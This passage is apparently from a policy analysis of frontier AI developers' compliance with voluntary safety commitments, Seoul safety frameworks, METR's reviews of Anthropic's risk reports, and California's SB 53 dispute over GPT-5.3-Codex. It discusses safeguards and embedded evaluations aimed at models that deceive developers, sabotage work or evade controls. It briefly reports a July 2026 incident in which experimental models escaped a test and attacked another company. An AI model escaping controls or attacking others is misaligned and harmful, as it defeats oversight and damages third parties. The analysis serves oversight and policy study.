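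The worst mistake would be to leave the figure out of the baseline, which should include voluntary conduct. Suppose a new law made all 30 indicators legal duties, and the four developers went from carrying out 77% of them to 95%. The law would have added 18 percentage points. An analyst who used 77% as the compliance rate under the law and assumed that companies would otherwise do nothing would credit the law with 77 points, all of which would have happened anyway. If the analyst used 77% for both the baseline and the policy scenario, the law would appear to have no effect. If the companies had already been carrying out 88% of the duties, the law would have added only seven points.

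The scores are better evidence of what companies do voluntarily than of what the commitments made them do. The White House may mostly have written down what the leading companies were already doing. The first seven signers averaged 69.0% and the eight that signed two months later averaged 44.6%, though both groups had more than 15 months before the cutoff. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. Some points were for work that predates the commitments, including two that Meta got for a climate partnership and a free AI course it had described in 2022.

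An analyst can use the study to build that baseline one duty at a time. All four frontier developers published safety evaluations of their flagship models, so a rule requiring this would have added little unless they were going to stop. Only OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of adversarial tests, and only they had agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to new models before release, so a rule requiring either would have changed what Google and Meta did. The four developers had 12 duties between them for protecting model weights and had publicly shown that they met five, so a rule that they all obeyed would have led them to meet between zero and seven more.

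The scores do not measure effectiveness, because a company earned its points for red-teaming by describing its tests, whether or not the tests found problems or the company fixed them.

The differences within public reporting may be more useful to someone drafting a rule than the average. All 16 companies published what their models could do, which also helps to sell them, but only five published results from adversarial testing. If a rule only required a report on each new model, every developer would probably submit one, but companies would have the most reason to leave out the test results that a regulator needs.

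## Safety frameworks promised at Seoul in 2024

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, companies promised to write and follow their own safety frameworks for dangerous models, whereas the 2023 White House commitments gave every company the same list of duties. EPA's chemical accident program also has plants write their own plans, but EPA can fine a plant that ignores its plan. A federal rule on frontier AI would probably build on the companies' frameworks, since the leading developers already have them. An analyst would therefore want to know whether the companies published their frameworks on time and followed them as their models became more dangerous.

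### What the companies signed

Britain and South Korea, the summit's hosts, announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on May 21, 2024, with 16 signatories. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI among them, along with companies based outside the United States, such as Mistral AI, Samsung and Zhipu AI. Meta and xAI also signed. Four more companies joined later, and the UK government last added names to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in February 2025.

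Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds, or levels of risk that the company would consider intolerable without safeguards, and explain what the company would do if a model reached one. If no safeguard could bring the risk back below the threshold, the company would not develop or release the model. Companies could withhold details that would increase the danger or reveal too much commercially sensitive information.

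According to Tech Monitor, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promises but said other regulatory measures would have to accompany them. He had some reason for caution. At the Bletchley Park summit six months earlier, four leading developers had agreed to open their models to government testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet done so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

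### Who published a framework

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, lists 12 companies with published frameworks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six signatories without one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two signatories published narrower documents. IBM summarized its existing governance practices, and Samsung wrote a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

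| | Signed | Published a framework | Published something narrower | Published nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original signatories | 16 | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Later signatories | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| All signatories | 20 | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

METR's list is undated, but the Future of Life Institute's later *AI Safety Index* (2026) supports it on two of the six companies. The index, which covers evidence up to June 3, 2026, reports that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework, and urges Mistral to publish a full one.

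Sixty percent of signatories published a framework, but every frontier developer that a US rule would cover did. This fits the idea that well-known companies carry out duties that outsiders can easily check. However, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published their frameworks before the summit, so the promise did not cause them to publish. Meta published its framework about a week before the Paris deadline. xAI posted only a draft in time, promised a final version within three months, and took about six. The deadline probably had some effect on Meta and xAI.

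The record on content was worse. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that campaigns for AI companies to keep their promises, checked the 16 original signatories just after the deadline. It concluded that most, including Meta and xAI, had not met all their commitments. By that stricter test, at most three of the five frontier developers complied on time.

### Safety reports that arrived after the model

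A framework is only useful if a company applies it to each new model, and outsiders mostly learn whether it did from the model's safety report. In 2025 several of these reports were late or missing. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its report in August.

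Google could answer that the first release was experimental, and OpenAI could answer that GPT-4.1 was less capable than models it had already tested. Both defenses may be right, but they resemble the power companies' argument that a major overhaul was routine maintenance, because in each case the company decides for itself whether the duty applies.

At least three of the five frontier developers therefore had a late or missing report that year. The share of launches with a late or missing report would be much smaller, since each company releases several models a year and most came with a report. A company that published late may still have run the tests, but nobody outside it could object before the release.

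### How the frameworks changed

Developers have strengthened some parts of their frameworks and weakened others. Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover models that manipulate people, models that act against their developers' intentions, and the internal use of new models. Meta added detail on how it identifies risks. But the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. Some made the pledge depend on what their competitors do.

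In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Early in 2026 it replaced that promise with version 3.0 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from stronger measures it recommends for the whole industry. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying of the stronger measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

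The argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone hands the lead to less careful ones. That could be true, in which case keeping the old pledge might have increased the danger. But every competitor can make the same argument, and the Seoul text had no exception for what rivals do. Anthropic and OpenAI have since said they support the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, all of these statements are conditional on several companies in several countries stopping at once on verifiable terms, and none specifies what would trigger a pause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, similarly interprets the company's share-sale filing to mean that Anthropic will bring in outside evaluators on its own, but that the rest of its plan to slow down depends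 on the industry.

Anthropic revised the policy again in July 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that August, lists changed thresholds for the automation of AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, along with new rules on what the company may redact. Anyone comparing it with the previous risk report, published only six months earlier, has to check first whether a rating moved because the models changed or because the threshold did.

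### When a framework changed what a company did

The best case for frameworks is Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company could not rule out that the model would help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon, so its policy required stronger safeguards. It released the model with classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers, and with tighter security around the model's weights. OpenAI took a similar precaution in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology under its own framework.

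Neither company canceled a model, but in 2026 Anthropic held back Mythos, which could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human help, and in June it publicly released a safeguarded successor, Fable 5. The Future of Life Institute describes this as the company's own judgment that Mythos was too dangerous to release without restrictions, so the decision is weaker evidence for the effect of a written threshold. OpenAI paused some work on its Astra model after a security breach, and that pause is better treated as part of that incident.

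The biological safeguards also show how a company can follow its framework and still leave a gap. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blogger's reading of the document, notes Anthropic's disclosure that it missed a gap in its classifiers for eleven months. The company then raised its risk rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons, though not above "low." A compliance score based on Anthropic's published safeguards would not have reflected the gap during those months.

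Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the gap, since probably nobody outside the company would have found it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought slightly better of the company for revealing alarming facts that it didn't have to, assuming it wasn't omitting the worst ones. Such disclosures complicate any count of violations, because a company that reports its own failures will look worse than one that keeps quiet.

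### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades nine AI companies twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each area, using weights they chose themselves, and the institute averaged the results. It keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed.

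| | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | C+ |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- | D+ |
| xAI | D | F | D | D- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F | F | F |

For safety frameworks, xAI got a D and Z.ai a D-, although xAI has published a framework and Z.ai has not. The reviewers explained that nothing in xAI's framework ties a breached threshold to a decision about releasing the model, so the thresholds are effectively non-binding. They gave Z.ai some credit for the Chinese regulations it works under. A count of published frameworks would treat xAI as compliant and Z.ai as non-compliant, but the reviewers saw little difference between them in safety.

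The better frameworks also had weaknesses. OpenAI's leaders can override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and the reviewers couldn't tell which body inside Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. The reviewers wanted all the leading developers to set measurable thresholds.

An analyst can't turn these grades into a compliance rate. The five frontier developers average about 1.8 on a scale where a C is 2.0, but the overall grade also covers matters like military contracts and user privacy. The experts graded on an absolute standard, so a company could keep every promise and still get a D for promising too little. A small part of the grade also depends on whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute itself organized.

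Companies also lose marks for not disclosing information, as they did in the scoring of the White House commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, although a company with a good safety program has an obvious reason to describe it.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

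Anthropic assesses its own risks in its published Risk Reports, and METR has reviewed parts of them, gaining more access over time. These reviews are the best available evidence of how a developer's self-assessment compares with an outsider's findings.

The first test concerned Anthropic's argument in February 2026 that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. Anthropic cited a survey of how its staff used the models. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little information, partly because the sample was small, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no." METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because later evidence, including METR's own tests, showed that the model couldn't do such work.

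A second review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), covered the danger that models act against their developers' intentions. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review but removed nothing.

The third review concerned a threshold in Anthropic's policy. The company says it will act when the pace of its progress doubles, so that its models improve as much in one year as they otherwise would have in two, and AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. The policy includes the second condition because a company can also speed up by hiring people or buying chips. The August report estimated the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two.

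METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but called it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR had read the private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the private and public versions. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2, and the company wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." One of its indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

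Describing 1.97 as "less than two" was accurate but misleading, because the uncertainty extended well above and below two. METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public version sounded too confident, but according to Zinner, most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned toward thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold in July.

METR also measured the acceleration, using benchmark scores of unreleased models, training data and interviews that Anthropic provided between August 12 and October 29. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team judged that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. AP (2026) reported much the same figure. METR's main analysis of benchmark scores put the speedup at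 1.9 times, and other reasonable assumptions gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. The team would not have been surprised by a true rate of 1.3 or 3. The team attributed roughly 80% of the current increase to AI.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, goes further and argues that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. So a well-informed reader, METR's own team and Anthropic could disagree in the same week about which side of the threshold the company was on.

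### Anthropic says it has met the threshold

Anthropic changed its position in the filings for its public share offering. On October 26, 2026, it warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2 it added that this had already occurred, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner, who compared the three versions, found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on the page for its policy.

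The day before the last filing, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy lets Anthropic count both expected and observed acceleration. This is sensible, since benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished, and a company that waited for them would act late. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a measurement, and Anthropic redacted its forecasts for future models.

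Anthropic has met the threshold but does not have to stop anything. It plans to record critical development work, use AI to search the records for misconduct by people or models, and do more research on security and alignment. The company said it was still evaluating the implications. If the policy had kept the pledge to pause, the same finding might have been very expensive, and Anthropic would have had a much stronger motive to conclude that 1.97 fell short of the threshold of two.

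Timing matters for any rule that relies on reports. Anthropic's August report described its models as of July 15. METR's correction came out sixteen weeks after that date, on November 5. In the meantime, Anthropic kept developing models at what METR judged to be about double the old speed.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members, who get company equipment and desks. METR publishes its own risk assessments. Anthropic can no longer veto these assessments but can require narrow redactions. SecureBio and Accenture also evaluate Anthropic's models, with less access.

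OpenAI's program is narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September to match the access Anthropic was offering. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessors to delay publication.

Two of them have described their terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months under agreed limits on access. The team will look for signs that models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests catch behavior such as deception. Apollo secured the right to publicly explain the limits on its work, so readers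 should at least learn what it could not see.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the program much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but praises the choice of assessors. OpenAI presented the program as fulfilling a different promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent evaluators. The program probably does fulfill that pledge, so whether OpenAI kept its word depends on which promise is being judged.

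Others doubt that embedded evaluators can check a company at all. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that METR is not, citing social ties between its staff and employees of AI companies, which METR discloses, and its lack of any authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The first point looks weaker since November, when METR publicly said that its host had understated something important. The second is no weaker, because METR can report that a company crossed a threshold but can't delay a model.

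The redactions are the more immediate limit. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about the acceleration, to avoid helping other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, acknowledged in a reply quoted by Brinsa that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR said that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal." Anthropic's reason is plausible, since revealing ways to speed up AI research could make everyone less safe. A government regulator with confidential access could read the evidence without publishing it, but the companies' own arrangements don't provide for such a regulator.

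### A standard the company can rewrite

A compliance rate compares conduct with a fixed text. Safety frameworks are not fixed, so the rate depends on which version the analyst uses.

Suppose a developer publishes a framework in 2024 and promises not to release any model that scores above 50 on a test of dangerous knowledge unless it adds expensive safeguards. Each time a new model is about to exceed the threshold, the company raises the threshold, so it never adds the safeguards.

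| Year | Model's score | Threshold in force | Follows the current framework | Follows the 2024 framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 40 | 50 | Yes | Yes |
| 2025 | 55 | 60 | Yes | No |
| 2026 | 70 | 80 | Yes | No |

The company complied three times out of three under the current text, but once out of three under its original promise. Neither rate shows how dangerous the models are, because the 2024 threshold may have been too low. Companies wrote the first frameworks before anyone had much experience with such tests, and a developer that could never correct a bad threshold would have to keep safeguards that protect nobody.

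Compliance is harder to score in the real record than in the example. Four developers weakened their pledges to pause. They have not violated the current texts, and nobody has shown that any of them had reached the point where the old pledge would have required a pause. But the changes removed a constraint on their later decisions, which a count of violations doesn't capture.

AI developers can change the text of their own safety frameworks. Coal companies under New Source Review could only interpret the words "major modification" generously, and when EPA sued, a judge read the same text that the company had. This difference matters more as governments make frameworks enforceable, as California has under SB 53. If a rule requires a company to follow its own framework and lets it amend the framework at any time, an analyst can safely assume nearly full compliance but can't infer any benefit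 from it, because a company that finds a safeguard too expensive can delete it rather than violate it.

A rule writer could narrow this gap fairly easily, for example by requiring a company to announce a weaker threshold some months before it takes effect and to follow the old one until then. An analyst could then judge a model released during the notice period against the old threshold. A longer notice period would make the compliance rate more informative, but it would also slow corrections that make a framework safer, so the delay should probably apply only to changes that loosen the framework. Someone other than the developer would have to decide which changes count as loosening.

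## The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex under California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026, and made frontier developers' voluntary safety frameworks legally binding. Five weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and a watchdog group accused the company of breaking the law. The dispute is the first public test of whether a frontier developer complies with a legal requirement to follow its own safety framework.

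### What SB 53 requires

The law covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties apply only to "large" developers, those that together with their affiliates earned more than $500 million in the previous year. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) summarizes the duties now in force, and an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) describes the bill in more detail and covers what legislators removed from it.

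A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, responds when a model reaches one, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased model weights, and manages the risks of using its own models internally. The law sets no standard for any of these. The company must review the framework every year and publish the new text with a justification within 30 days of any material change.

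With each new or substantially modified model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It must confidentially send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use every three months, unless it tells the office it will follow another reasonable schedule.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Legislators narrowed the definition late in the process, so the theft of a model or the loss of control over one counts only if somebody dies or is hurt. A breach in July 2026 exposed the gap this left.

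The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal channel and monthly updates on their reports. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticized late amendments that narrowed who qualifies and left contractors unprotected. "Illusion" is probably too strong, because California's general labor law already protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law. An engineer outside the safety team is therefore covered when reporting that the company broke its framework, but less clearly covered when reporting that the company followed a dangerously weak one.

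The attorney general enforces the law and can seek up to $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million and would have required independent audits from 2030. Legislators dropped both provisions in response to opposition.

New York and Illinois have since passed laws on the same pattern. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes that pattern as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in 2027, is stricter on compliance. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers, while California gave the job to an emergency agency and to prosecutors with many other laws to enforce.

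### The missing safeguards

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which it has used since 2023. The rating is for models that could automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or find and exploit software flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI was not sure the model could do either. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a safety report published on February 5, explains that OpenAI could not rule it out because the model had passed the preset thresholds on all three of the company's hacking tests.

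A High rating triggers safeguards against people misusing the model. It also triggers what OpenAI calls misalignment safeguards, in case the model deceives its developers, hides what it can do or sabotages their work. OpenAI described the misuse safeguards at length, including classifiers that block dangerous requests and identity checks for heavy users. The Midas Project alleged that the misalignment safeguards were missing.

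Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported the allegation on February 10, along with OpenAI's reply that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53." OpenAI argued that its framework required misalignment safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability.

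For five months, OpenAI had been monitoring how its staff's coding agents behaved, and it took the results as a sign that the model had little tendency to misbehave. But the monitoring system reviewed actions only after the model had taken them. OpenAI conceded that the system was not adequate for a Safeguards Report, the document in which the company shows that its protections are good enough.

### Two readings of the same table

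The dispute centers on a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that describes the danger at each capability level in one column and lists the safeguards in the next. For High cybersecurity, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" and doesn't mention autonomy. Autonomy does appear in the danger column, where the framework warns that "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, such a model could get around the company's controls, including its sandboxes and monitoring.

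The Midas Project reads the safeguards column on its own. OpenAI reads the two columns together, so that a safeguard applies only when the danger it addresses could arise. Other passages are relevant to which reading is right.

| Passage in the framework | What it provides | Whom it favors |
|---|---|---|
| High cybersecurity, safeguards column | Misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use, with no condition about autonomy | Midas Project |
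| High cybersecurity, danger column | A model could escape controls if it also has long-range autonomy | OpenAI |
| Separate entry for long-range autonomy | A model with this ability and a High rating in any category needs a misalignment report | Midas Project |
| List of arguments a company can use to show a model is safe | The model lacks the ability to act autonomously | Partly both |

The third passage is a problem for OpenAI's reading. If a highly rated model with long-range autonomy already needs a misalignment report whatever its category, then the special requirement for cybersecurity adds almost nothing under that reading. OpenAI could answer that the third passage lists the report only as a "potential response," and that the cybersecurity row makes it a requirement.

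The fourth passage helps OpenAI on substance, because a model that can't act autonomously is less dangerous and the framework allows the company to argue this. But the framework lists it as a claim to make in support of the safeguards, which suggests that OpenAI should have written the report and argued the point there. That would have been difficult, because OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks. The Midas Project pointed out that the company's previous, weaker model already led global benchmarks for autonomous work.

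Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a group that sponsored SB 53, told his followers that the text did not look ambiguous to him. According to Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the Midas Project's own account, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. All of them wanted tighter AI rules before this dispute began. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* is less partisan evidence, because it was posted when the text came out in April 2025, ten months before anyone had a stake in the answer. It concluded that a High cybersecurity rating "probably" triggers misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment.

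The Midas Project has the better reading, though OpenAI's is not frivolous. OpenAI wrote the disputed wording itself and could have changed it the week before the release. SB 53 would have required only that OpenAI publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Instead, OpenAI explained its "intended meaning" in a note to the safety report and promised to clarify the wording in a later version.

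SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. In the committee's summary, that exception applies only to statements. So if OpenAI honestly misread its own framework, it has a defense against the charge that it misled the public, for instance by writing that it was "activating the associated safeguards," but not against the charge that it failed to follow the framework.

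### What the state has done

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has not announced any case about GPT-5.3-Codex, so nobody with authority has decided which reading is correct. In February his office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws and would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

The Midas Project then made a second, simpler allegation. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet legal requirements such as SB 53's. In it, the company committed to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no tiers in the safety reports for the next three major releases (the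 GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September). The Midas Project counted at least three violations during the year.

OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied. It had assessed the models under the older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. But the Midas Project says that framework has no assessment for loss of control. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, though SB 53 requires a summary of the assessments in each model's public report. This allegation would be easier to prove than the first, because it depends on what a published document contains.

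The dispute also counts against the idea that famous companies reliably carry out duties that outsiders can check. Anyone could have noticed the missing tiers in June. If OpenAI was careless, full compliance is too generous an assumption even for publishing duties, and if it had decided that the tiers weren't worth publishing, the assumption is even less realistic.

California's only lawsuit against OpenAI concerns the July breach, in which experimental models escaped from a test and attacked another company. In late September the California Attorney General's Office (2026), in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, said it was investigating that incident and monitoring the industry's compliance with state law. The first page of its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in mid-November,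 cites California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws but not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies," which is close to what SB 53 forbids. The unfair-competition law lets the state sue over any unlawful business practice, so a violation of SB 53 could still become part of the case.

The choice of older laws may be a sign of SB 53's weakness, or may only reflect the remedies those laws offer. A court can order a company to stop a nuisance, and such an order is worth far more to the state than a $1 million penalty.

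### What a $1 million fine can deter

Economists have a standard way to predict when a fine will work. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell set it out in *The Economic Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (2000), building on work by Gary Becker in the 1960s. OMB made the same basic comparison in 2023, between the cost of complying and the penalty a firm can expect. Adding the other losses that a violation could bring, a firm complies when

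C < pF + L

where C is the cost of complying, p the chance that the state imposes a fine, F the size of the fine, and L the expected loss from everything else, such as lawsuits and lost customers.

Take a developer that earns $10 billion a year, or about $190 million a week. It takes in $1 million, the largest fine for one violation, every 53 minutes. Suppose that a safeguard would delay a new model by a week and that the model would have raised that week's revenue by 5%. The delay then costs about $9.6 million. (Some of that revenue would come later anyway, and revenue isn't profit, so this is on the high side.)

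The chance of a fine is lower than the chance that somebody notices a violation. Outsiders noticed within days in the case of GPT-5.3-Codex, but the state would still have to bring a case and win it. If there is a 30% chance that it sues and a 50% chance that it wins, then p is 15%, and the expected fine for one violation is $150,000, or eight minutes of revenue. The fine would have to be about $64 million to outweigh the cost of delay alone. Restoring the original $10 million maximum would raise the expected fine to only $1.5 million, and New York's $3 million fine for repeat violations is also far too low. A court could count several violations, but it would take 64 of them, each fined the full $1 million, to reach $64 million.

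This is why an ambiguous rule is much weaker than a clear one. Vague wording lowers the chance that the state wins, and probably the chance that it sues at all, even if the company is famous and the press finds out quickly.

Under Polinsky and Shavell's model, a fine makes a firm take account of all the harm it risks when it equals the expected harm divided by the chance of paying it. With a 15% chance of paying $1 million, the firm acts as if skipping the safeguard did $150,000 of expected harm. That is the right amount if skipping it raises the chance of a $1 billion disaster by about 1 in 6,700. For a $100 billion disaster, the fine is large enough only if the added chance is below about 1 in 670,000. Nobody can measure probabilities that small for an AI model, so the state cannot show that its fine is adequate.

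The fine may be enough to secure compliance with duties that cost little to meet. Adding four risk tiers to a report the company is already writing takes perhaps a few days of staff time, and p could be well above 15% if the omission is obvious. On this arithmetic, OpenAI had no financial reason to leave the tiers out, unless it preferred not to publish its tier for loss of control.

### The other losses

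Gallagher argues that $1 million does little to deter companies like OpenAI, which she says is valued at $730 billion. She would clearly be right if the fine were the only cost, but L in the formula could be far larger. Suppose the developer in the example is worth $200 billion and being caught has a 5% chance of lowering its value by 0.1%. The expected loss is $10 million, slightly more than the delay would cost. The firm should then comply, almost entirely because of the possible fall in its value rather than the fine.

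Reputation works this way only if customers and investors care about the violation, and so far there is little sign that they do. Business customers choose a coding model for how well it writes code, and a dispute about two columns of a table is hard to explain to them. After the February allegation, OpenAI did not withdraw the model or concede the point, and by June it was publishing reports without the tiers it had promised in May. This is weak evidence that reputation had little effect, since a company that sincerely believed it was complying would have done the same.

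Litigation is a bigger threat. In addition to California's suit, Florida's attorney general had gone to court to stop the company's most advanced work, Wheatley (2026) reported in September in *Florida AG asks court to prevent OpenAI from advancing its frontier models*. If a court order delayed the hypothetical developer's new model by three months, the delay would cost about $125 million at the same 5%. Even a small chance of such an order outweighs any fine under SB 53.

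But lawsuits like these tend to follow harm. California went to court over an attack on another company, nine months after OpenAI's alleged violation over GPT-5.3-Codex. That alleged violation had hurt nobody and brought no public action. Fear of such suits gives a company a reason to prevent accidents, whether or not a rule requires it, but much less reason to complete a report that would not have prevented one. Liability for harm should raise safety in the baseline as well as under the rule, so an analyst can't use it to argue for a high compliance rate and then credit the result to the rule. Liability is also the weakest deterrent against the very largest disasters, which would cost more than the company is worth.

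Political risk is harder to value. A developer that violates a mild law risks prompting a harsher one, and OpenAI seems to have seen some advantage in supporting a stronger law. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reported in August that the company wanted SB 53 amended to expand its safeguards. In March, however, the White House had recommended that Congress override state AI laws, without proposing any federal requirement for safety frameworks. A company that expects Congress to do so has less to fear from breaking SB 53. A federal analyst would also have to decide whether to include SB 53 in the baseline, since a federal rule might arrive together with a statute that overrides the state law.

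The model treats a company as one calculating person, but an engineer who objects or a lawyer who dislikes risk can get a company to comply even when the calculation favors noncompliance. Experts on OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, its internal review panel, judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, but they knew the consequences of the opposite finding. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original framework, has described the same problem there. In remarks Gallagher quotes, he said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities," though he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls because of it.

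### Frameworks that are easy to follow

A developer can also lower C, the cost of complying, by promising less. Anthropic, which had supported SB 53 in the legislature, published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law just before it took effect. According to Gallagher, the framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Anthropic's more detailed commitments stayed in its separate Responsible Scaling Policy, which no law enforces.

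Having two documents isn't necessarily evasion. A company might reasonably want to keep experimenting with an ambitious policy without risking a fine for each mistake, and it might have cut that policy if SB 53 had made it binding. But an auditor would probably find, as Gallagher remarks, that Anthropic followed its compliance framework, and that finding would provide almost no evidence of lower risk.

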